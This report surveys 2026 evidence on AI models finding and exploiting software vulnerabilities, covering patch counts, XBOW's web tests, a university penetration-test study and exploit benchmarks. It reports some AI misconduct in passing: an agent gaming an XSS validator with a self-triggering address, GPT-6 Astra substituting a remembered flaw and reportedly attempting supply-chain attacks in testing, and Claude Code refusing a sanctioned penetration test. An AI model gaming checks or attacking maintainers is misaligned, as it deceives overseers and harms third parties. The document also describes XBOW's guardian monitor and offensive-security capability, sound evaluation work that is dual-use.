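Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month. IT之家's *微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) gives monthly counts from the news site BleepingComputer.

| Period | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 549 | 762 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

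Microsoft fixed more vulnerabilities in October than in all of 2020, the previous record year, when it fixed 1,261, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). For November, Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 1,093 fixes. The difference from BleepingComputer's 1,235 is the 142 flaws in Edge, a browser built on the open-source Chromium code.

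AI probably explains much of the growth, but the totals don't show how much. In May, Microsoft said in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that the growth was "not driven by any one model or any one change". Reports had been rising for years as automation improved and more researchers took part. Microsoft had found a greater share of that month's flaws itself, many of them with AI, and some outside researchers had used AI too.

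Through June, Microsoft fixed only 39% more flaws than in the same months of 2025. From July to November, it fixed more than eight times as many as a year earlier. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published in July, describes scanning Windows with MDASH, a harness that uses models from several developers. The models debate each candidate finding, and a separate system then tries to prove the findings that remain. The timing suggests that this scanning contributed to the increase. But monthly counts record when Microsoft released a fix, not when someone found the flaw, so some of the increase could come from working through a backlog.

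Microsoft has better evidence about MDASH itself. *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the system found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. Microsoft also tested it on two Windows components, comparing its findings with five years of confirmed flaws. MDASH found 96% of the known flaws in one component and all of those in the other. These tests measure recall, which most of the other results leave out. A company with detailed records of its own past flaws is well placed to run them. As with the CyberGym benchmark, though, results on known flaws may not carry over to undiscovered ones.

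Few of Microsoft's flaws are known to have been exploited. By the October release, only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities had entered CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list in 2026, while Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. In September, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative wrote on his blog that he had seen no matching rise in active exploits "yet", CyberScoop reported. The number of fixes is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks Microsoft has prevented.

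AI can still help with flaws that attackers are using. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Patch-Flut im November* describes an Outlook flaw that criminals exploited before Microsoft patched it in November. Opening a file prepared by an attacker made Outlook send the attacker a scrambled form of the user's password, which the attacker could use to impersonate the user. Microsoft credits two researchers, and one of the credits mentions Claude.

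### Why companies patch their own code faster

Anthropic says companies patch faster than open-source projects because they are fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A company can assign paid programmers who know the product and already have tests for it, without having to convince an outside maintainer that the flaw matters and wait for them to find time. Palo Alto Networks had patches for its initial findings five weeks after it first used Mythos Preview. By contrast, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November.

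That comparison is somewhat biased in the companies' favor. Palo Alto Networks published its 75 issues once patches were available, which guaranteed a high repair rate, while Anthropic's dashboard also counts reports still waiting for a patch. Any findings the companies haven't fixed stay private.

Owning the software helps most when the company also runs it. Cloudflare can update its own network, and Palo Alto Networks could patch its online services without customers doing anything. For firewalls that customers run themselves, Palo Alto Networks could only make patches available. Fierce Network's *Palo Alto* cites an average delay of 55 days before companies install patches.

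Microsoft's customers have the same problem on a larger scale. They often test updates before installing them to make sure other software keeps working, and a thousand fixes a month adds to that work. Microsoft is using AI to choose the most relevant tests for each fix, while people still review the code. If a fix causes trouble, Microsoft can reverse that one change, so customers don't have to remove the whole update and lose its other protections.

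### Unit 42 offers the method to customers

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research and consulting arm, now sells a similar search of customers' systems. SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026) describes how the models look for vulnerabilities, wrong settings, leaked passwords and unmanaged systems. Unit 42 then simulates an attack to see whether an intruder could use each weakness and how far they could get. Its consultants check the results and rank repairs by how many attack routes each would close.

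The service uses several models and assigns each task to the one that handles it best. Unit 42 added an OpenAI model for security work in August and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nine days later, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Both developers restrict access to these abilities, so an approved consultant is more valuable to customers who can't get access themselves.

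According to Palo Alto Networks' *Putting OpenAI Cyber Models to Work for Defenders* (2026), 36% of the exposures found in the company's early work match no known CVE. These aren't necessarily zero-days, because the CVE catalogue lists flaws in software products, and a leaked password or a badly configured server at one company would normally have no entry. The company says many of these exposures involve several gaps that matter only in combination. Finding them could help a customer, because a scanner that only looks up known flaws would miss them. But the company doesn't say how many exposures or customers the percentage is based on. The other 64% presumably matched known CVEs, which ordinary scanners are built to find.

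Unit 42 has also searched code that neither the company nor its customers own. Its *Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports that its NOVA system found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects in two months, 99.4% of them previously unreported. The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* describes three stages: agents plan the search, rank possible flaws and then try to prove the strongest ones. AI therefore did at least some of the confirmation, and Stenberg's experience with curl shows that a maintainer's verdict can differ greatly from an AI's.

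Palo Alto Networks presented NOVA's results alongside new firewall software that can block attacks on a flaw before a patch is available. The more unpatched flaws there are, the more customers need such a product. The results may still be accurate, but the company has a reason to publish its largest numbers. Its reported 30% false positive rate and Cloudflare's account of patches that broke other code are more credible because they do little to help sales.

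## XBOW's comparison of models on web application testing

Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Cisco could give their models the source code of everything they searched, but someone attacking a company's website usually has only the site itself. The security company XBOW sells automated penetration tests that work with or without source code. A customer points XBOW's agents at a web application, and the agents look for flaws and try to prove each one with a working exploit.

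In black-box testing, testers can only use the running site, while in white-box testing they can also read the code. Black-box testers have to guess at the code behind each response from the site, but they see the effects of server settings that the code doesn't show.

Some flaws appear only when parts that are safe on their own are combined. Suppose a shop uses a library that makes a thumbnail of any web address, and passes it whatever address a customer types. Both the shop's code and the library do what their programmers intended. But on this server the library can also reach an internal page that lists other people's orders, so a customer can request a thumbnail of that page. A reviewer reading the code could easily miss this, while a tester finds it by typing in the internal address.

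### The May 2026 evaluation

Anthropic gave XBOW early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and ten of the company's experts tested it. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, published the results in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026). The main test was XBOW's web exploit benchmark, a collection of open-source web applications in which the company had previously found flaws. XBOW freezes each application at the faulty version and runs its agents against it. An agent gets 80 actions, each a script that can use ordinary commands or XBOW's attack tools. It passes only if it exploits the flaw and the exploit is validated, so describing the flaw correctly is not enough.

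XBOW's staff used Mythos Preview both inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in XBOW's own agents. Ziegler separates the two set-ups because tools, instructions and access to a live site all change the results. Testers who worked with the model interactively found weaknesses in XBOW's own code and, within a week, several new flaws in open-source software. Ziegler gives no scores comparing the two set-ups, so the evaluation doesn't show how much XBOW's agent software improves the results.

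On the benchmark, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. When both models could also read the source code, it missed 55% fewer.

Those percentages make the gain look larger than it is. Three weeks earlier, in *GPT-5.5* (2026), Ziegler had published absolute miss rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 18% for Opus 4.6 and 10% for GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.6 did equally well in both tests, Mythos Preview missed about 10.4% of the flaws, and the share found would have risen from 82% to just under 90%. That would put Mythos Preview roughly level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was releasing to the public. In *GPT-5.5 and XBOW*, Ford (2026) puts GPT-5.5's reduction in misses at 44%, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 42%.

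### Actions, tokens and dollars

Ziegler nevertheless calls Mythos Preview a significant step up over every existing model. His case depends on how one measures effort.

A limit of 80 actions favours models that write long scripts. Claude Opus 4.7 at first looked weaker than Opus 4.6 on this measure. Ziegler explained in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (2026) that Opus 4.6 wrote ambitious scripts that tried several ideas at once, while Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps. With the same number of tokens, Opus 4.7 got further. XBOW left Opus 4.7 out of the chart that compares Mythos Preview with other models by number of actions.

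Ziegler therefore also compares the models by how many tokens they write. He replaces the hit rate with the odds of success, the hits divided by the misses. A hit rate of 82% gives odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 90% gives 9 to 1, so the odds nearly double although the model finds only a tenth more flaws. Odds suit a buyer who worries about each missed flaw, but they also magnify small differences between models that find nearly every flaw. Ziegler writes that, token for token, Mythos Preview finds flaws with "absolutely unprecedented precision".

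Mythos Preview's tokens are expensive, though. Anthropic had said that the model would cost five times as much as an Opus model. After adjusting for estimated running costs, Ziegler found Mythos Preview reasonably efficient for someone who wants high accuracy, but found that a cheaper model with more time could achieve more for less money. Mythos Preview therefore leads when models are compared per token, but not per dollar. SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* confuses the two comparisons when it reports that GPT-5.5 did better on a fixed token budget.

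### A benchmark built from XBOW's own discoveries

Like CyberGym, XBOW's benchmark contains only known flaws. XBOW's own agents presumably found the ones in its benchmark, so a model that misses 10% of them probably misses a larger share of the flaws on a customer's site.

In *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, XBOW's Ziegler and Knorps mention that the models XBOW uses have roughly a third of their findings in common. That figure can hardly come from the benchmark, where two models that find 82% and 90% of the same set of flaws must have at least 72% of the set in common. If it comes from real assessments, each model misses many flaws there when used alone.

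The test also has few difficult cases left. In April, Ziegler wrote that GPT-5.5 with access to source code had "effectively killed our benchmark". When so few misses remain, a handful of applications can produce a large percentage change, which may partly explain Mythos Preview's 55%. Newer models' training data may also have included public reports of the flaws. Outsiders can't check any of this because XBOW keeps the benchmark private, and Ziegler doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

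XBOW has commercial reasons to publish these results. It announced a partnership with OpenAI (XBOW, 2026) on the day it published its GPT-5.5 test, and Ford's post also announces GPT-5.5 as part of XBOW's product. But XBOW uses models from several developers, so it has more incentive to argue that every model needs a system like XBOW's around it than to promote OpenAI's.

A competitor with a similar incentive got much lower scores from models without added tools. For *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five web applications with 118 known flaws. Frontier models that received only a web address and an instruction to test the site found 4% to 8% of the flaws. With a browser and a tool for intercepting web traffic, they found 10% to 19%. Agents with a fixed testing routine for each type of flaw detected more than half in each family. These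 researchers sell specialised security models, and they measured the last figure differently from the first two. Still, agents in their test have to find everything wrong with a site, which is closer to what a customer wants than rediscovering a flaw that an agent has found before.

### Taking away the code or the site

XBOW also tested how models performed when they lost access to either the code or the live site. Losing the live site hurt performance more than losing the code, even though a tester could in principle find every flaw in the benchmark from the code alone. Without the site, Mythos Preview's performance dropped greatly, but the other models' dropped even more, which fits Ziegler's view that reading code is Mythos Preview's greatest strength. Mythos Preview performed best when it had both the code and the live site.

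The scoring helps to explain this, because a model needs a working exploit to pass, and exploits are hard to write without testing them. A model attacking a database through a search box may have to guess how the site treats quotation marks. On the live site, it can see from an error message that its first guess was wrong and try another. With only the code, it has to predict the whole exchange correctly. A model could therefore identify the right flaw from the code and still fail.

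The experiment is good evidence that live access helps a model prove a flaw, but weaker evidence that models reading code overlook more flaws. Ziegler concludes more broadly that live access often matters more than source code, and he openly calls such access XBOW's "value proposition". He may well be right about real websites, where some flaws come from settings that aren't in the code, but the benchmark excludes such flaws.

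### Weaker results on exploits and judgement

Ziegler rates Mythos Preview as extremely powerful at auditing source code, and good but less powerful at validating exploits. That seems to contradict Epoch AI, which saw the model's clearest advance in building exploits. They may be describing different work, since turning a memory error into control of a computer can take a long chain of precise steps, while many web flaws need only the right request once found. In XBOW's tests on Chromium, where memory errors are common, Mythos Preview found more real bugs with fewer false alarms than earlier approaches.

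The model rejected false positives better than many earlier models, but sometimes dismissed real flaws because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria. It also tended to overstate how much its findings mattered in practice, as the maintainers of curl and Temporal found.

A model that attacks a live site also has to judge whether its own commands could do damage. XBOW's researchers hand-labelled a set of scripts near the boundary between safe and unsafe and asked models to classify them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, classified 90.1% correctly, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. Ziegler considers Opus 4.6 the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview because XBOW had tuned the instructions for Haiku.

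Mythos Preview's disagreements with the labels were often defensible, because it followed the rules literally while Opus 4.6 followed their purpose. For example, if a rule forbids deleting customer records, a script that overwrites every record with blanks complies with the wording but still ruins the database. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the scores don't mean that the model misjudges a fifth of ordinary commands.

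Ziegler and Knorps describe how a separate guardian at XBOW uses fixed rules and another model to check each of the attacking model's commands before it runs. If the guardian blocks a command, the agent has to make a new plan, and XBOW stops agents that keep proposing unacceptable actions. The guardian blocked agents running xAI's Grok 4.5 at least as often as those running several other models, but XBOW almost never had to stop the Grok agents because they accepted the correction. Ciccone (2026), in *Mythos and GPT-5.5 Will Find a Lot of Vulnerabilities. Is That Enough?*, adds that XBOW monitors the customer's site and backs off if the site slows down.

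### Proof from outside the model

An agent can be wrong about a flaw even after testing it. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk by an XBOW researcher (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), describes an agent that appeared to have read a server's password file. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, it had instead read the password file on its own machine.

Better judgement alone won't solve this, because flaws are rare. Suppose a large site has 10,000 places that accept input from visitors, and ten of them are faulty. A model that judges each place correctly 99% of the time will flag about ten real flaws and 100 harmless places, so only about one warning in 11 will be right.

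XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary software that uses no AI. In some tests the company hides a long random string where no outsider should be able to look, such as in a file on the server or another user's private profile. Nobody could guess the string, so an agent that returns it must have got in. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a site's database, the agent has to provide two requests, one meant to make the database pause for one second and the other for five. The checking software sends both and measures the difference in delay, which demonstrates the flaw without reading or changing any data. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* describes a suspected SQL injection in Z-Push, an open-source synchronisation server, that the system reported only after the delays proved consistent.

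Models have also passed these checks without finding a real flaw. One validator looked for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. It opened an address the agent supplied and waited for a pop-up message. One agent supplied an address that was itself a command to show the message, so the message appeared without the website playing any part. Random strings are harder to fake, but XBOW can plant them only if the site's owner cooperates or on its own copy of the software.

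The owner may also have intended the effect that a test demonstrates. Some home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file, and software can't easily tell that from a flaw. According to Ciccone, most of XBOW's checks are mechanical, but for complex flaws in business rules, XBOW compares the finding with a generated threat model, a description of what attackers might try to do. That description can be wrong. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, claims zero false positives, which is believable for the random strings but much less so for business rules. Dahiya and colleagues similarly claim that their own mechanical check can't produce false positives, yet they report a false positive rate of up to 20% for the system that uses it.

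Other researchers have adopted the same principle. *OpenAnt* (2026), for example, describes a system that builds a test environment for each suspected flaw, runs the exploit in an isolated container and then discards it.

Validators offer less protection against a site that hides a successful attack. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) placed a program between five models and a deliberately vulnerable web shop. They ran 225 pairs of tests, each pair with one test using the shop's true replies and one using altered replies. In one set, whenever an agent broke in through the login page, the program replaced the reply with an error message. The agents took a median of 14 more actions, but none of the models recovered a properly supported finding. A validator that read the same page would have received the same error. Measuring the database's delay might still have worked, because the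 program altered only the content of the reply.

### XBOW's later tests

XBOW has since tested cheaper models, mostly without giving them source code. *The Rise of Affordable Models* places Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 just below Opus 4.6 and compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to a strong closed model from several months earlier. Mythos Preview remained stronger than both. But a customer with a small budget and plenty of time might do better with GLM-5.2, which is cheap enough to keep trying after an expensive model would have used up the budget. For medium budgets, *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* recommends Grok 4.5.

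The newest test listed on XBOW's *AI Evaluation* page compares Grok 4.7 with Grok 4.6. The page lists no test of GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so readers can infer little about the strongest models of December 2026 from XBOW's ranking of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### AI agents and human testers on a live network

XBOW says that in 2024 its system matched a senior tester's 40-hour assessment in 28 minutes. XBOW has also submitted more than 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of flaws, and it reached the top of the US leaderboard with 285 reports, according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Both results show that the agents find real flaws, but neither is a controlled comparison, because people on a leaderboard choose their own targets and hours, and a company can run thousands of agents at once.

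Prepared challenges make comparison easier but are less realistic. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes 54 such challenges, on which an AI agent cost $109, compared with $17,218 for equivalent human labour. The agent was at least as fast as the people but worse at strategy.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested professionals and AI agents on a real university network with about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search it for up to ten hours, and gave the AI agents the same type of computer and the same targets. The agents included ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module checks that findings are reproducible. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and technical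 difficulty, with more points for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it.

| Tester | Valid findings / submitted | Score | Professionals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 | 9 of 9 others |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 | 9 of 10 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 / 7 | 23.6 | 0 of 10 |
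| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5 appears three times, with scores ranging from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the harness. XBOW's evaluation lacks this comparison, which supports Ziegler's claim that the surrounding system matters. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, GPT-5 did about as well in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, so a good harness may help only on large, messy targets. Claude Code, a programming assistant, refused the task and found nothing.

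The ten human testers in the study found 49 vulnerabilities combined. Individually they found between 3 and 13, and only two of them found more than the best version of ARTEMIS. Dahiya and colleagues summarise the study by comparing the testers' combined total with the 9 vulnerabilities that agents found.

The study's headline cost comparison is also too favourable to the agents. Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version used GPT-5 and beat only half the participants. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

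The agents made mistakes that a person looking at a screen would avoid. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server answered "200 OK", when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page in the browser, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. Its reliance on text commands helped once, on an old server whose outdated encryption kept modern browsers from loading it. The professionals gave up, but ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

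The researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four of the flaws it had missed, to test whether it could exploit them. It then found each one at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was identifying where to look.

Ten participants are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one to two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether an agent could avoid detection. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones probably have less trouble with graphical pages. In XBOW's test of clicking the right button on a login page, Opus 4.6 succeeded 54.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 98.5%. Nobody seems to have repeated the university study with newer models to see whether they also need fewer hints.

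## Benchmarks and simulated networks with known answers

The ten professionals who searched the university network found 49 vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many they missed. The same is true of the searches of Firefox and curl. To measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a search finds, testers need a target whose flaws they already know, because they planted the flaws themselves or because the flaws have since become public.

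DARPA, the US military's research agency, added vulnerabilities to open-source projects for the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Competing systems searched the projects and scored points for both finding and patching flaws. Lbath and colleagues list these systems among those that could find and patch flaws in open-source projects by 2025. They treat success on the planted flaws only as benchmark evidence and base their conclusions on flaws in real software.

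Testing agents on old flaws avoids the worry that planted ones are unrealistic. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested coding agents on 20 Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions, without giving them the source code. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex found 61 of the 64 (95%) and Claude Code found 49 (77%), while a conventional code analyser found at most 35. Neither agent produced a working demonstration of any flaw, so a firm using them this way would find most of these flaws but its staff would have to prove each one. The researchers' own system, which adds tools for examining and debugging Windows programs, found all 64 and demonstrated about two-thirds of its cases.

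### Turning Firefox crashes into exploits

Many newer tests give the model a known flaw and measure whether it can build a working exploit. Anthropic did this with 50 known crashes in Firefox 147, after removing browser protections that a real attacker would also have to defeat. In 250 attempts, Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (72%). Including partial successes, its success rate was 84%, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card.

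Nearly all of the 181 exploits must have relied on the two easiest flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts, but full success fell to 4.4%. The model could evidently choose which crashes to work on, because five attempts at each of two flaws would have produced at most ten exploits.

The trial still shows a large difference between the models, because Opus 4.6 had the same two easy flaws available and rarely got even partway. But the "181 working exploits" figure measures how reliably Mythos Preview could use a few good flaws, and the 4.4% is a better guide to how it handled the rest.

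### Exploits for 898 old flaws

By May 2026, academic researchers had published two larger tests of the same skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 old flaws in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, in the Linux kernel and in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that input into an exploit.

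The target contains a random secret that only unauthorised code can read. The model passes if it submits the secret and a second model judges that the exploit used the intended flaw. The main results below are from tests with standard defences switched off.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
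| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4%, although GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel. No model could score 100%, because some of the flaws don't let an attacker run code. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws do. If the share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

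Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times, but the count falls to 157 without the 69 cases that the second model classified as not using the intended flaw. The lower count is right for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so 226 may be the better measure of danger.

Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6, but it gave up after an average of 14 minutes instead of 67, so its seven successes may understate its skill.

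GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost about $23 each, but that figure excludes failed attempts. The average across all attempts was about $35, and the whole benchmark cost roughly $31,000, or $260 per working exploit.

### Where models get stuck

ExploitGym scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. *ExploitBench*, by Lee and Brumley (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University, instead divides exploitation into 16 steps. Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties. The first steps are to reach the faulty code and make the program misbehave. Later steps require increasing control over the program's memory, first inside V8's sandbox and then outside it. At the last step, the attacker can run any code.

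The test uses 41 flaws in V8, with all the defences of the released version switched on. The model receives the patch, as an attacker studying an N-day would, but no input that triggers the flaw. Nine models made 2,337 attempts.

The eight public models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 reached the last step, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, the ninth model, reached it on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues count 21, because they include runs in which the harness prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time.

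This result helps explain why older benchmarks no longer separated the best models. CyberGym, for example, counts a crash as a success. Two models can both cause crashes reliably even if only one can take over the program.

Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench itself, and Lee and Brumley's team verified the results from the transcripts. Anthropic also ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials on ExploitGym. It had little room to inflate its models' results on ExploitBench, because ordinary software scores every step. For some of the lower steps, the software compares how the faulty and patched programs behave, and for most of the higher ones it sets randomised challenges.

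ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool, while ExploitGym allows 120 minutes. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit penalises models whose providers respond slowly. This may have affected Mythos Preview, which used 102 minutes on average, while GPT-5.5 used 70. However, XBOW found that a cap on the number of actions favours models that try several ideas in one long script.

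### Triggering a flaw without being handed one

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an earlier stage of the work. It uses 344 old flaws from V8, SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model has to write the triggering input itself. GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, while GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 13, or about 4%.

A common rule for grading such answers accepts an input if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. This rule can reject correct answers. If a flaw can be reached by two routes and the patch closed only one, an input that takes the other route will crash both versions. Lee and colleagues therefore run each input on the old, patched and latest versions and have a model interpret the results. When they compared the model's verdicts with the correct ones, 99.1% of the answers it accepted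 were right, and it accepted 97.2% of the right answers.

Lee and Brumley, by contrast, avoid model judges because they consider them biased and inaccurate. Each choice is reasonable for its test, because software can check whether an exploit ran its code, but deciding which flaw caused a crash often takes judgement.

The work on SEC-bench Pro also turned up three flaws that weren't among the 344. Two were zero-days in V8, and the third, in SpiderMonkey, duplicated an existing report. One of the V8 flaws let an attacker escape the sandbox and earned $20,000 from Google's bug bounty.

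A benchmark that only credits listed flaws would score such a discovery as a failure. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *SWE-Test* that recall against a list of known flaws is biased, because nobody can list every flaw in a real program.

SWE-Test measures an underlying skill, creating inputs that make a specific piece of code run. For example, a program that reads images might have code that runs only if the image is more than 50,000 pixels wide and has no title. The model has to create a file that meets both conditions. A fuzzer has already produced such a file, which the model can't see, so the testers know a solution exists and can check the answer automatically.

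Qwen3.8-Max did best of the models tested, solving 55.0% of the 60 tasks when it could check how close each attempt had come and 50.0% when it couldn't. This feedback nearly doubled the average score of the seven models that Shi and colleagues ran in Claude Code, from 19.3% to 36.4%. The models usually reached the right function but failed to work out exactly what the input had to contain. Results also depended on the harness. GLM-5.2 solved 41.7% of the tasks in Claude Code but only 10.0% in a simpler harness.

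All the models came from Chinese developers, so 55% isn't the limit of what AI could do in 2026. Reaching code is also only one part of finding a flaw in it. In a separate trial, Shi and colleagues gave five models 12 hours with each of 11 programs that a fuzzer had already searched for 72 hours. The models found 13 distinct bugs, which people confirmed.

### The UK's simulated networks

A serious intrusion usually takes many steps on many machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built simulated company networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the main one, The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

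AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the network has about 20 machines in four sections and that the model starts with access to it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

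| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the figures for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In an earlier test, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten attempts. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's rise from two to three is not evidence of improvement, and Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could also be luck. Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence that the newer version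 was stronger.

By August, more models could complete The Last Ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, reported with the British institute that four publicly released closed models had done so, the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 completed it only once, but this matters because its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the model for anyone to download, after which no company could monitor its users or withdraw it.

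These networks have no human defenders and lack common defensive software. A model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. A real company might notice an intruder at step 5 and shut it out, so completing all 32 steps in the simulation doesn't show that a model could complete them on a real company's network.

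### Remembered answers

Scores rose quickly during 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the following results for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| ExploitBench method, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

OpenAI's comparison lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 70% on ExploitBench and 22.0% on ExploitGym. Anthropic says its Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on both.

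Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench combines the steps achieved in five attempts per flaw, and that the model had the patch and debugging tools. The score therefore doesn't mean that Astra can break into any browser.

The flaws in the original test are also public, as are their patches and sometimes working exploits, so information about them may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI warns that this may have raised the score. Socket reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different one that was already known.

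OpenAI built the set of flaws from June to August to address this. The drop from 100% to 39.0% suggests that memory helped, but memory can't explain the whole drop, because the two figures seem to measure different things. OpenAI describes the newer test by how often a model could run its own code, the last of the 16 steps, while the original score gives credit for every step.

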